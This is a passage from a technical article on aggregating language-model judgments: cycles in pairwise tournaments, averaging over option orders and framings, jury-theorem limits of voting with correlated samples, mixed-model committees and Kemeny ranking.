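These results are compatible because a baseline can matter without a cycle. Under strong stochastic transitivity, if A beats B at least half the time, then A does at least as well as B against every third model, so every baseline gives the same order. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o violated this slightly. They were even against each other, but against Claude 3 Opus GPT-4-Turbo won 72% of the time and GPT-4o 68%. (Sampling error in close win rates may explain some of the reshuffling too.)

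Xu and colleagues recommend a full round robin followed by a Bradley–Terry fit. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4% (Spearman) and from 82.1% to 86.3% (Kendall). The fit ranks models by Borda count, so the ranking no longer depends on a single baseline, but it does depend on which models are in the pool.

### Judging one aspect at a time

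In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) ran knockout tournaments in which several judges vote on each match. Each judge considers one aspect, such as logical soundness or factual accuracy, and can abstain. The program asks each judge to compare the candidates twice, once in each order, and tosses a coin if the answers conflict. The method scored highest in 14 of 15 combinations of generator and task. The table gives accuracy for two of the tasks, with GPT-5.2 generating eight candidates and GPT-5-mini judging in the methods that use a judge.

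| Selection method | Competition mathematics | Legal chess moves |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality vote | 26.9% | 52.7% |
| Best-of-N with a reward model | 30.1% | 58.3% |
| Most approvals from the aspect judges | 36.6% | 62.0% |
| Knockout, five votes from a general judge | 31.2% | 61.7% |
| Knockout, votes from five aspect judges | 39.8% | 70.0% |

Five different criteria worked better than asking one general question five times, but they also bring back Condorcet's problem. Guan and Du report that each aspect judge was transitive on 89% to 98% of triples. They don't report the rate for the majority vote, which decides the matches and can form a cycle even if every judge is perfectly transitive. Suppose three judges would mark three proofs like this:

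| Proof | Logic | Edge cases | Clarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 7 | 20 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 3 | 18 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 8 | 19 |

Sample A beats B on logic and clarity, B beats C on logic and edge cases, and C beats A on edge cases and clarity, so choosing by a majority of aspects produces a cycle. Adding up the marks instead gives the ranking A, C, B, provided that marks are comparable across aspects. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* shows that a majority over three aspects can produce cycles of any length and strength, even though each aspect is transitive.

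The bracket had little effect on accuracy. Over five random brackets per problem, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the chess task ranged from 68.7% to 71.3%. But accuracy doesn't change when one correct candidate replaces another, so the winner may have varied more than accuracy did. A full round robin on the same task reached 75.7%, against 70% for the knockout. Only 80% of the problems had any correct candidate, so the round robin eliminated more than half of the errors that better selection could have avoided, using four times as many comparisons. Guan and Du nonetheless conclude that the knockout captures most of the available signal.

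Users can also give an aspect extra weight by giving its judge more votes. Adding a conciseness judge with three votes, when the others had one each, shortened the chosen solutions to one set of mathematics problems by 13% to 16%. If one judge had more votes than all the others combined and never abstained, it would decide every match. The results would be as transitive as that judge's choices, but the other aspects would no longer count.

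### Independent marks against tournaments

Ma and colleagues found that scoring proofs independently worked better than comparing them in tournaments. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems, and human experts marked all 464. The best selector had o3 mark each proof five times, using the reference solution and marking scheme, and chose the proof with the highest median mark. Its chosen proofs averaged 4.14 points out of 7, close to the 4.62 of a perfect selector. It beat both knockout and round-robin tournaments, which also used o3, at every batch size.

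Much of this advantage probably comes from the marking scheme, since independent scoring without it chose considerably worse proofs. The scale also mattered, as the average fell to 2.48 when o3 could only label proofs correct or incorrect, because those labels don't distinguish an adequate proof from an excellent one.

Comparisons may have done better in Guan and Du's experiments because yes-or-no labels are coarse. Their aspect judges either approved a candidate or didn't, so five judges could give it only six possible totals. Guan and Du also tried a reward model with a finer scale, but it was fairly small and had no marking scheme for each problem. Independent marks are therefore probably the better choice where a detailed scheme exists, and storing them ensures transitivity and menu consistency. An eight-point scale will still produce ties among 16 proofs, so the program needs a fixed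 rule for breaking them.

### Using all the comparisons at once

A knockout can lose the best candidate in a single bad match. Yao, Gastpar and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Consistency*, avoid this by combining independent scores with comparisons across the whole batch. They group the samples by final answer and choose the answer a with the highest value of

μ · S(a) + B(a) − V(a).

S(a) is the sum of the independent scores of the samples that give a. B(a) is a kind of Borda score. For each answer in the batch, it averages the probability that the judge prefers a sample for a to a sample for that answer, then adds up the averages. V(a) is a penalty that grows when samples for a get different results against the same opponent. μ sets the weight of the independent scores.

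In one example, six models attempted a competition problem, and only one gave the correct answer, 254. A plurality vote chose 128, which had two votes, and best-of-N chose 0, which the judge had rated as certainly correct. A knockout eliminated 254 when it narrowly lost to 128. Joint Consistency chose 254 using comparisons across the batch. On a set of hard problems, a version of Joint Consistency that used only comparisons improved accuracy by more than 20% over a vote weighted by independent scores, even when it compared just the four most common answers.

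The scorer gives every answer a number, so it can always rank the answers in a batch. But each number depends on the other answers in the batch, as a Borda score does. Removing a losing answer can therefore change the winner, so the method is not menu-consistent.

### Training a judge on consistent verdicts

Another approach is to train the judge to produce fewer cycles. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) filtered the verdicts of a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, before using them to train a smaller judge. For each question, it found groups of answers in which a chain of preferences leads from every answer to every other. It ranked the answers within each group by number of wins, then discarded all verdicts that contradicted the ranking. About 80% of the data remained.

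The discarded verdicts seem to have involved harder or more ambiguous pairs. In the 2026 version of *ELSPR*, human annotators agreed with each other on 34.4% of the discarded pairs and 52.6% of the kept pairs. The large model agreed with people on 51.2% of the discarded pairs and 80.6% of the kept ones.

Training on the filtered data instead of all of it reduced the share of answers in cycles from 64.3% to 50.5%, while agreement with human judgments rose by only 0.6 points. The 50.5% isn't directly comparable to the triad rates of a few percent in other studies, because it counts answers rather than triples. If a judge ranks seven answers consistently, except that it prefers the last to the first, all seven are in a cycle, although only 5 of the 35 triples are circular.

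## Averaging over option orders, paraphrases and framings

Drawing more samples can't remove a bias that comes from the prompt, because every sample shares it. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time when the prompt lists A first, but only 40% of the time when it lists B first. With a thousand samples per prompt, A wins a clear majority under the first order and B does under the second. Averaging over the two orders gives A 55%.

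Answer-position biases are shrinking but uneven. Li and colleagues found that, with the same prompt to think step by step, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied with the position of the correct answer by only 3.6 points in English but by 20.8 points in Chinese.

### Every order, or only some

K options can be listed in K! orders. Averaging over all of them makes the choice independent of the original order, because the program uses the same set of lists whichever order it starts with. This takes 2 model calls for two options and 24 for four, but 3,628,800 for ten.

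A system that already draws many samples can shuffle the options for each call. Its average then approaches the average over all K! orders without extra calls. The choice of orders matters when the system can make only a few calls.

Sorting the options alphabetically before a single call also makes the choice independent of their original order, but the bias remains and now favours options whose names come at one end of the alphabet.

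### A model that always picks the first option

If a model always picks the first option, option A gets 100% in one order and 0% in the other, for an average of 50%. This is a tie, and careless tie-breaking can turn it into a cycle. Suppose A is $3,000, B is a car and C is $3,500, and a model always picks C over A but picks whichever option comes first when the car is one of them. A program that breaks ties alphabetically will return A over B and B over C, which forms a cycle with the model's real preference for C over A. Ranking by average win rate avoids this, with 0.75 for C, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for A.

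Mazeika and colleagues interpret such position-driven answers as indifference. Two later results fit that reading. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that position bias occurred mainly on menus where the two options were close in utility. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks and found that answers changed with the order mainly when the model's two leading options had similar probabilities.

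But a position-driven answer can also hide a preference. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, asked a very small Qwen model, with its weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory, which items would be most useful during a power failure. It answered "A" in all four rotations of the list, so each option got one vote. The average probabilities still favoured the right answer, flashlights and batteries, by 38% to 24%. (Their rule for choosing the example required the average to be right, so it illustrates the mechanism but not how often it works.)

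Suppose a model's log-odds of picking option A are d + b when A comes first and d − b when it comes second, where d is its preference for A and b is the bonus for coming first. The mean of the two is d, so the bonus cancels. With d = 0.5 and b = 3, the model picks A 97% of the time when A comes first and 8% of the time when it comes second. Taking the majority answer from each order gives a tie, averaging the probabilities gives 52% for A, and averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 62%.

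In Khan and colleagues' full results, averaging probabilities, averaging log-probabilities and voting were about equally accurate over four option orders, but averaging log-probabilities left the fewest answers that depended on the order.

### What rotation leaves in

The usual shortcut is to rotate the list, which takes K calls instead of the K! needed to try every order. Each option appears in each position once, so a preference for a position cancels out in the average. But rotation doesn't balance the order within each pair. For three options, the rotations are ABC, BCA and CAB, the same lists that produce the voting paradox. A comes before B in two of them, B before C in two, and C before A in two.

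Suppose A's probability rises by 6 points when A comes before B and falls by 6 points when it comes after. The average effect is +2 points over the rotations of ABC (ABC, BCA and CAB) and −2 points over the rotations of the reversed list (CBA, BAC and ACB), so the system's choice can depend on which list it starts from. Now suppose A's probability also rises by 6 points when B comes before C and by another 6 when C comes before A, and falls by the same amount when either order is reversed. Every rotation of ABC meets exactly two of the three conditions, so A gains 6 points in each rotation (6 + 6 − 6), and averaging over them does not reduce the gain.

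Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, call these effects precedence cycles. Reversing a list turns every "before" into "after", so averaging over a set of lists that includes each list's reverse cancels the effects. With four options, this takes no more calls than rotation.

| Design | Lists | A comes before B in |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC | 3 of 4 |
| Williams design | ABDC, BCAD, CDBA, DACB | 2 of 4 |

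For four options, the Williams design (1949) consists of two lists and their reversals. Each option appears in every position once and comes directly before every other option once. If the number of options K is odd, balancing both positions and reversals takes 2K calls, so three options require all six orders.

Yuan and Yuan tested seven open-weight models on exam questions with six options. They estimated how far the average over six option orders was from the average over all 720 possible orders, as a share of the total variation that order causes.

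| Model | Six random orders | Rotation | Williams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.6% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 16.5% | 11.1% | 6.6% |

The Williams design left 61.2% less error than rotation for Qwen and 40.0% less for Gemma. Across all seven models, changing the random starting list changed the final answer 4.3 to 7.8 percentage points less often. Accuracy rose by only 0.69 points on average, which missed the significance threshold that Yuan and Yuan had set in advance. A small gain is unsurprising because a better design brings the answer closer to the model's own average over all orders, and that average may be wrong.

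The two designs fail to cancel the same number of independent patterns, but the Williams design does better because real models' order effects are mostly simple and the patterns it misses are more complicated. The role of precedence cycles is less certain. Yuan and Yuan's planned test of whether these cycles explain why rotation did worse than random pairs of reversed lists on Qwen also missed its threshold.

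Rotation is also a standard way to check a model for order sensitivity, but the check misses the same variation that averaging over rotations fails to remove. The 24 orders of four options fall into six groups of four, where each group contains the rotations of one list. The total variation in the model's probabilities is the variation within groups plus the variation between them. Averaging over one group removes only the variation within groups, which is also all that an audit of one group can measure. A model whose answers depended only on the circular arrangement of the options would therefore show no order sensitivity in a rotation audit. Rotation audits captured 86% to 95% of the variation in the seven models, and Williams audits captured 91% to 98%.

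Khan and colleagues averaged over the four rotations of each option list and, separately, over the four rotations of its reverse. The two averages chose different answers on 19% of questions for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and on 15% for one with 1.7 billion. Single orders disagreed on 42% and 28%, respectively.

### Why correcting for a favourite letter is not enough

A cheaper remedy estimates how strongly a model favours each answer letter and divides that preference out of its probabilities. Ok and colleagues show what this can and can't do. If a program asks a question in every rotation and the model sticks to one option, its answers land once on each letter. Only questions whose answer changes can make some letters more common than others, so

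unevenness = flip rate × positional skew.

Unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers. The flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes. The skew is the same standard deviation, calculated over only the questions whose answer changes. A model that flips on 40% of questions with a skew of 0.1 has the same unevenness as one that flips on 10% with a skew of 0.4.

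Dividing out the letter preference mainly reduced the skew and left almost all the flips in place. Multiplying each option's probabilities from an order and its reverse removed about a third of the flips. Both methods roughly halved how much accuracy depended on the correct answer's position, so they would look about equal if only that dependence were measured. Some of the questions that stopped flipping consistently got the same wrong answer.

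### Order sensitivity in decision models

Order effects are especially risky when software acts on a choice that nobody reviews. A decision model takes a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option in a single pass, so it suits jobs such as routing customer requests or picking an agent's next tool. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested ten of these models, including OpenAI's Decisions API. They asked each question with K options in K different orders, so that every option appeared once in every position. Worst-case accuracy, the share of questions that a model got right in all K orders, was 13.5% to 64.2% below average accuracy on a set of hard exam questions.

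The gap widened as the lists grew. On one task that involved classifying users' requests, OpenAI's model lost 2.2% of its accuracy with 4 options and 55.8% with 151. Part of this growth comes from the measure, because a longer list means more orders to get right. A model that failed independently in 1% of orders would answer 96% of questions correctly in all 4 orders, but only 22% in all 151.

The losses also compound when a task takes several steps. On web tasks, the most robust model's worst-case success rate was 88.8% of its average at the first step and 53.8% by the fifth. If each step independently kept 88.8%, 55% would remain after five steps. By the tenth step, nine of the ten models took different paths in more than half of the comparisons between two orders.

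Liu and colleagues then built their own 1.7-billion-parameter decision model and tested eight remedies on it. The table gives averages over three test sets from outside the training data.

| Remedy | Passes per question | Average accuracy | Worst-case loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 59.5% | 12.4 |
| Dividing out a position preference | 1 | 59.6% | 14.1 |
| A separate temperature for each position | 1 | 59.6% | 12.5 |
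| Training twice on reshuffled options | 1 | 58.7% | 11.8 |
| Averaging eight random orders | 8 | 60.5% | 4.4 |
| Averaging all K rotations | K | 60.5% | 5.0 |
| Shortlisting, then averaging rotations | several | 60.3% | 0 |
| Encoding each option separately | 1 | 48.8% | 0 |
| Tree attention | 1 | 59.0% | 0 |

The first two corrections failed because they applied the same adjustment to every question, while most of the order sensitivity varied from question to question. Rotation did worse than eight random orders on the test sets with 10 and 60 options, even though it used more passes there, which fits Yuan and Yuan's argument. Shortlisting removed the sensitivity completely, presumably because the program always starts the rotation from the same list, but it processed 14 to 32 times as many tokens.

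### Building order invariance into the model

Tree attention removes information about option order instead of averaging over it. In an ordinary language model, each token draws on all the tokens before it, so the network's representation of the second option depends on the first. Tree attention blocks the links between options and numbers the tokens of every option from the same starting position. Each option still draws on the question, and a final token draws on all the options, but the calculation contains no information about which option came first. A model trained this way matched the original's average accuracy of 67.9% across Liu and colleagues' seven test sets. Adding tree attention without retraining lowered accuracy by 1.1 points.

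Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, apply the same idea to general language models and prove that the output can't depend on the order. They also explain why the shared numbering needs the blocked links. Without them, the network couldn't distinguish "Paris is great" and "London is awful" from "Paris is awful" and "London is great", because both pairs have the same words at the same position numbers. In practice, their models also need higher numerical precision, because hardware rounding errors can otherwise make the output depend on order.

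A smaller study suggests that changing the architecture works better than changing the training data. *Maya a1* (Khan and L, 2026) found that the open decision model Laya changed its answer on 25.8% of 951 questions when the options were reordered. Further training cut this to 11.4% with the options in fixed order, 7.2% with shuffled options and 0.5% with a layout similar to tree attention. Another language model wrote and labelled the questions, but how often the answers change doesn't depend on whether the labels are right.

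Order invariance doesn't guarantee transitivity or menu consistency. In Liu and colleagues' version of tree attention, the final token attends to every option, so removing one can change how the others compare. Their separate encoding guarantees both properties, because each option's score is independent of the other options. But this method lowered accuracy by more than ten points on the out-of-domain tests, partly because the network processes the options without access to the question. On questions that ask which option is *not* true, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 44.4%.

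### Paraphrases have no complete list

The orders of K options form a finite set, and weighting them equally makes sense because no order is more correct than another. Paraphrases have no complete list and no obvious weights. Suppose the choice is between A and B, and A's probability is 0.7 and 0.6 under two wordings that stress risk and 0.3 under one that stresses benefit. The average is 0.53, so A wins. If someone adds another benefit wording that also gives 0.3, the average falls to 0.475 and B wins. Averaging within each framing first and then across the two gives 0.475 with or without the added wording, so the duplicate doesn't change the result. Someone still has to decide what counts as a framing and how much weight to give each one.

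Testing each wording separately can miss answers that change between wordings. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on questions from law, medicine, finance and robotics, varying the wording to hint at an answer while keeping the facts the same. High accuracy on each wording didn't guarantee stable answers across them. A model that is 90% accurate under each of two wordings could still give different answers to 20% of the questions.

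Small changes of format can also affect a model's answers. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), turning a neutral A/B question into a yes/no question raised the number of English answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, though the models were already a generation old. *DeFrame* (2026) reports that switching between positive and negative framings substantially changed a model's measured social bias. According to *Framing Matters* (2026), instructions, step-by-step reasoning and direct adjustments to a model's internal activity have so far only partly protected against framing effects.

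Some changes in framing, however, change the question. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that if two paraphrases can legitimately be read differently, different answers aren't evidence of failure. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gave people moral dilemmas in a basic version and in three variations that added emotional, relational or consequentialist context. People chose the rule-breaking action 57% of the time in the basic version, and more often in every variation. The relational details had the largest effect on people, while most language models responded most strongly to the consequentialist ones. If the added details are reasons for a different choice, averaging over the versions doesn't answer any question someone might ask.

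### "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?"

Approving and opposing are close enough to opposites that reversing the question gives a more controlled test. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put twenty moral dilemmas to ten frontier models in 1.35 million trials. Each dilemma offers a course that breaks a moral rule for the greater good and one that follows the rule. Let p₊ be the chance that the model endorses the rule-breaking course when "yes" endorses it ("Do you approve?"), and p₋ the chance when "no" endorses it ("Do you oppose?"). Then

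stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1
format bias = p₊ − p₋.

A model that always answers "yes" has p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0, so its stance is 0 and its bias is 1, the maximum. A model that always picks the first option produces the same tie.

With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91, close to a model that answers "no" to everything. Huang also swapped the printed order of "yes" and "no", which split this bias into −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for its position. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, seemed nearly unbiased at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it favoured the affirmative verdict by +0.42, whichever label stood for it. The yes/no test can miss this because "yes" always stands for the affirmative verdict, so a bias towards affirming can cancel a bias against the word "yes".

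Averaging over labels and printed orders therefore does not remove the bias towards affirming. Also asking the opposite question cancels it, provided that opposing an action really is the opposite of approving it. Reasoning changed the mix of biases but did not eliminate them, and all 23 model configurations had at least one bias statistically distinguishable from zero.

The models still had fairly stable underlying views. Huang had them rate both courses of action on numerical scales in 24 logically equivalent ways, and the resulting stances typically varied by only about 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the models answered in free text and another model recorded the decision, the results correlated with the ratings at a median of 0.87. For these dilemmas, much of the inconsistency came from the answer format, so averaging over opposite questions can recover a real leaning.

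### When to average and when to abstain

Averaging makes sense when everyone agrees that the variation is irrelevant, as with option order, and the answers lean the same way. The system should also record how much the answers disagreed across orders, because disagreement helps identify wrong answers. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, a correct answer had more agreement across four orders than a wrong one about 70% of the time for the smaller model and 80% for the larger, counting ties as half. Confidence in a single pass can be used to choose which questions are worth running in extra orders. Laya changed its answer on 54% of the questions in its least confident third and 8% in its most confident third.

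If the average is close to a tie, the system can report a tie or pass the decision to a person. The program probably has to enforce this, because models seldom abstain unprompted. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer, in cases where the ranking left the answer open. For example, someone who ranks apples, pears, plums and figs in that order might prefer either apples and figs or pears and plums. Two models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", though they correctly answered every matched question that had a definite answer. A system can also abstain too readily. The order filter on summary judges removed almost all cycles but left many pairs undecided.

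An average of 50% can mean either that the model is indifferent or that it has no usable preference. Changing the stakes can help distinguish the two. GPT-4o, for example, was indifferent between a car and cash only over a limited range of prices. If position still decided the answer at both $100 and $1 million, there would be no sign of a stable preference, and the system shouldn't present an average as one.

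When answers are stable within each framing but differ between framings, the average may describe a view that the model never expresses. Wasson and colleagues, for example, found that a model's pooled moral ranking did not appear in any of its separate choice sets. Chawla and colleagues warn that averaging can also merge coherent orderings that different users would endorse. If a system recommends one treatment when the prompt stresses length of life and another when it stresses comfort, it would do better to ask the patient which matters more.

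## Majorities as evidence of truth and as statements of preference

More samples may help to establish which of two treatments lengthens life more, because a majority answer to a factual question is evidence, though it can be wrong. They can't settle whether a patient should prefer a longer life or a more comfortable one, because a majority answer to a question of values shows only what the model tends to choose. Answers are counted the same way in both cases, so the tally alone isn't enough to tell whether a majority is evidence of a fact or a statement of preference.

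### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting majorities on matters of fact comes from the same 1785 work by Condorcet as the voting paradox. Suppose that one of two answers is correct, that every voter picks it with the same probability p, which is above one half, and that the voters err independently. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, states the theorem's two conclusions: the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right tends to 1. For an odd number of voters n, that chance is

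P(majority right) = Σ C(n,k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over every k above n/2,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n.

| Independent voters | Majority right, p = 0.6 | Majority right, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If voters are right less than half the time, the theorem implies that the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong. Karge lists later versions of the theorem that cover plurality votes over more than two answers and voters of unequal ability whose average accuracy is above one half.

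In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct answer the main metaphysical assumption behind all jury theorems. They also argue that independence and competence are in tension, and that the infallibility of huge groups follows from unjustified premises. Samples from one model show this tension. Separate calls are independent on any single question, but the model may be wrong more often than right on that question. The model may be right more often than wrong over a whole set of questions, but its errors are then correlated, because the same questions are hard for every sample.

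### What voting does to one model's accuracy

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) prove in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* that as samples accumulate, voting accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is right. Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions and is right 90% of the time on 60 of them and 30% of the time on the other 40. Single samples score 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% on average. A large vote gets the 60 right and the 40 wrong, for a score of 60%. Voting gains 6 points on the easier questions but loses the 12 points that single samples earn on the harder ones.

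Voting would help a model that was right only 60% of the time on the easier questions. Its single samples would score 48% overall, but a large vote would again score 60%.

| Samples | 90% right on 60, 30% right on 40 | 60% right on 60, 30% right on 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 48% |
| 3 | 67% | 48% |
| 11 | 63% | 48% |
| 101 | 60% | 59% |

Here, the effect of voting over a few samples is a poor guide to its effect over many. The more confident model gains a point with three samples but starts to lose as more are added, while the less confident model has gained almost nothing after eleven.

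### How many votes the samples are worth

A common way to express the problem is the effective number of votes. Correlation limits votes as it limits averages: if every pair of N votes has correlation ρ, the vote share varies as much as it would with N_eff independent votes, where

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which never exceeds 1/ρ. For samples of one model, ρ comes entirely from differences between questions. It equals the variance of the model's accuracy across questions, divided by a(1 − a), where a is its average accuracy. In the table above, ρ is 0.39 for the more confident model and 0.09 for the other.

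Fortuna and Bertalanič measured ρ for 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 20 billion parameters, on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The values ranged from 0.53 to 0.97 and averaged 0.78. At that average, thirty samples are equivalent to 1.3 independent votes, and so are three thousand. Increasing the number of samples from 2 to 30 raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points, depending on the benchmark. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, at least one of thirty samples was right on 54.4% of questions, compared with 34.3% for a single sample, but voting achieved almost none of this possible gain.

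The formula can mislead if one puts N_eff into the jury theorem. The more confident model's samples are worth up to 2.6 votes, and three independent voters with 66% accuracy would score 73%. Yet the large vote scores 60%. N_eff describes how much the vote share varies, and it can't show whether the model leans the right way on a given question. Fortuna and Bertalanič give a safer limit for questions with two possible answers. In the long run, voting can change accuracy, up or down, by at most

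2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ).

With an accuracy of 50% and a correlation of 0.78, the limit on the gain is 11 points. In their data, the actual gain averaged only 11% to 21% of that limit.

Most of these models had to state their answer before explaining it, which limits how much their samples can differ. Two reasoned first anyway, and their correlations were lower, averaging 0.66 against 0.81 for the rest. Using thirty samples raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points, while the other models changed by between −1.0 and +1.0. One of the two often hit its token limit before answering, so part of its gain may come from finished samples making up for unfinished ones. The results for these two models are consistent with the large gains from self-consistency in models that reason in text.

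Artificial variety is less useful. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised one model's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, ρ fell and more questions had at least one correct sample, but accuracy under voting stayed the same because the extra variety was in the wrong answers. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports a similar result from a mathematics competition with a five-hour computing limit. Its system gave voters different strategies, such as trying small cases or working backwards, in the hope that their errors would differ. This didn't help, and the choice of model mattered far more.

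### Committees of different models

Mixing different models usually reduces the correlation between their errors, because the models have different weaknesses, but a mixed committee can still do worse than its best member. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. When models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

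Equal voting and shared errors could both explain the gap. Equal voting can make a majority less accurate than its best member, even if all errors are independent. For example, if one voter is right 90% of the time and four others 60%, their majority is right only 79% of the time. In the Colombian test, however, shared errors are the main cause. The 15 models were right about 75% of the time on average, and if their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

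Manrique and colleagues add that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answer but that no unsupervised rule can recover it. The figure is weak evidence of knowledge, since fifteen random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would be a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know which model was best.

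Small models that judge other models' answers show the same pattern. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters check solutions against a reference answer and mark them as correct or incorrect. They formed all ten possible three-member juries from the five best judges. The juries scored between 88.82% and 89.61%, while the best single judge, Phi-4, scored 89.55%. The best jury's lead of 0.06 points is smaller than the standard error of about 0.12, and the jury required three times as many model calls. Three judges with Phi-4's accuracy and independent errors would have scored about 97%.

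Adding members can't fix this if they share errors. In a model that *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses, every voter has accuracy α, and hidden normal variables with correlation ρ determine who errs. The error of an unlimited committee is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, a single voter errs 20% of the time and the unlimited committee still errs 12% of the time. In this model, the majority vote is already the best possible rule, so a cleverer way of counting would not help. The designer needs members whose errors differ.

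### Choosing members whose errors differ

The simplest approach is to avoid counting near-copies as separate votes. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, applies the effective-vote formula within families of related models. Five relatives with a correlation of 0.8 count as 1.2 votes under the formula, but as five in a flat vote. The remedy is to take a majority within each family and then a majority of the families. If five relatives answer A and two unrelated models answer B, the flat vote returns A by 5–2, while the family vote returns B by 2–1. The family vote works best when the families differ in size and each family is right more often than wrong. It has no advantage when all families are the same size.

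A shared developer may be a poor proxy for shared errors. Manrique and colleagues found that models grouped by ability more than by company, with Claude Opus 4.5 answering more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. But their measure includes agreement on correct answers, and two models that are each 90% accurate must agree on at least 80% of questions, however different their errors are.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, predict shared errors without looking at test answers. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them in pairs, because two responses with similar structure take up less space together than two unrelated ones. To exclude effects of length and character frequency, they subtracted the value expected from the same responses with their bytes shuffled.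 Pairs of models that were further apart on this measure chose the same wrong answer less often on ten separate benchmarks. Differences in meaning between responses were not linked to fewer shared errors once this measure was held constant.

They then picked the 200 most diverse of 501,942 five-model committees and compared them with random committees of similar ability. An answer needed at least three votes.

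| Per 100 questions | Diverse committees | Similar ability, random |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

Choosing for diversity removed about a tenth of the wrong answers. Tieman and Markou suspect the gain was modest because today's models are too alike.

Mixing models helps more with numerical estimates, because an overestimate can cancel an underestimate. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that may span many orders of magnitude. Averaging many samples from one model cut the error by only about 6%, because the samples for each question shared most of their error. A team of five models from different developers had an average error of 1.45 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.95 for its average member and 1.80 for its best. On questions with a single right answer, the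 best five-model team they found scored 83.2%, well above its members' average but below its strongest member's 86.8%.

Committees can also protect against manipulated inputs. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input* (2026) points out that if more than half of the models keep the right verdict whatever an attacker does to the input, the majority verdict also stays right. This guarantee doesn't require independent errors. The paper also reports that, in its experiments, the errors of models in mixed committees were weakly correlated enough for voting to be effective.

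A bare majority isn't always the best threshold. When a committee reviews code changes, accepting a faulty one may do far more harm than rejecting a good one, which favours requiring more votes for approval. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that shared errors can change which threshold has the lowest expected loss. Its model, fitted to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, predicted the losses on new items.

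### Kemeny's rule and the most likely ranking

When the samples rank options by a fact such as size or date, the true answer is an ordering, so a cycle must contain an error. Suppose the earlier cycle came from comparing cities by population, with 100 samples per pair splitting 60–40 for A over B, 60–40 for B over C and 55–45 for C over A. One or two of these three majority verdicts must be wrong. Kemeny's rule resolves the cycle by choosing the ranking that agrees with the most votes.

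| Ranking | Votes that agree, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| ABC | 60 + 60 + 45 = 165 |
| BCA or CAB | 155 each |
| ACB or BAC | 145 each |
| CBA | 135 |

Peyton Young showed in 1988 that this ranking is the most likely to be true under a simple model of error, which goes back to Condorcet. In that model there is one true ranking, and every vote on every pair independently matches it with the same probability q, which is above one half. A ranking that agrees with k of 300 votes then has likelihood

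q^k · (1 − q)^(300−k),

which rises with k. If q is 0.55, the observed votes are (0.55/0.45)^10, or about 7.4, times as likely under ABC as under BCA.

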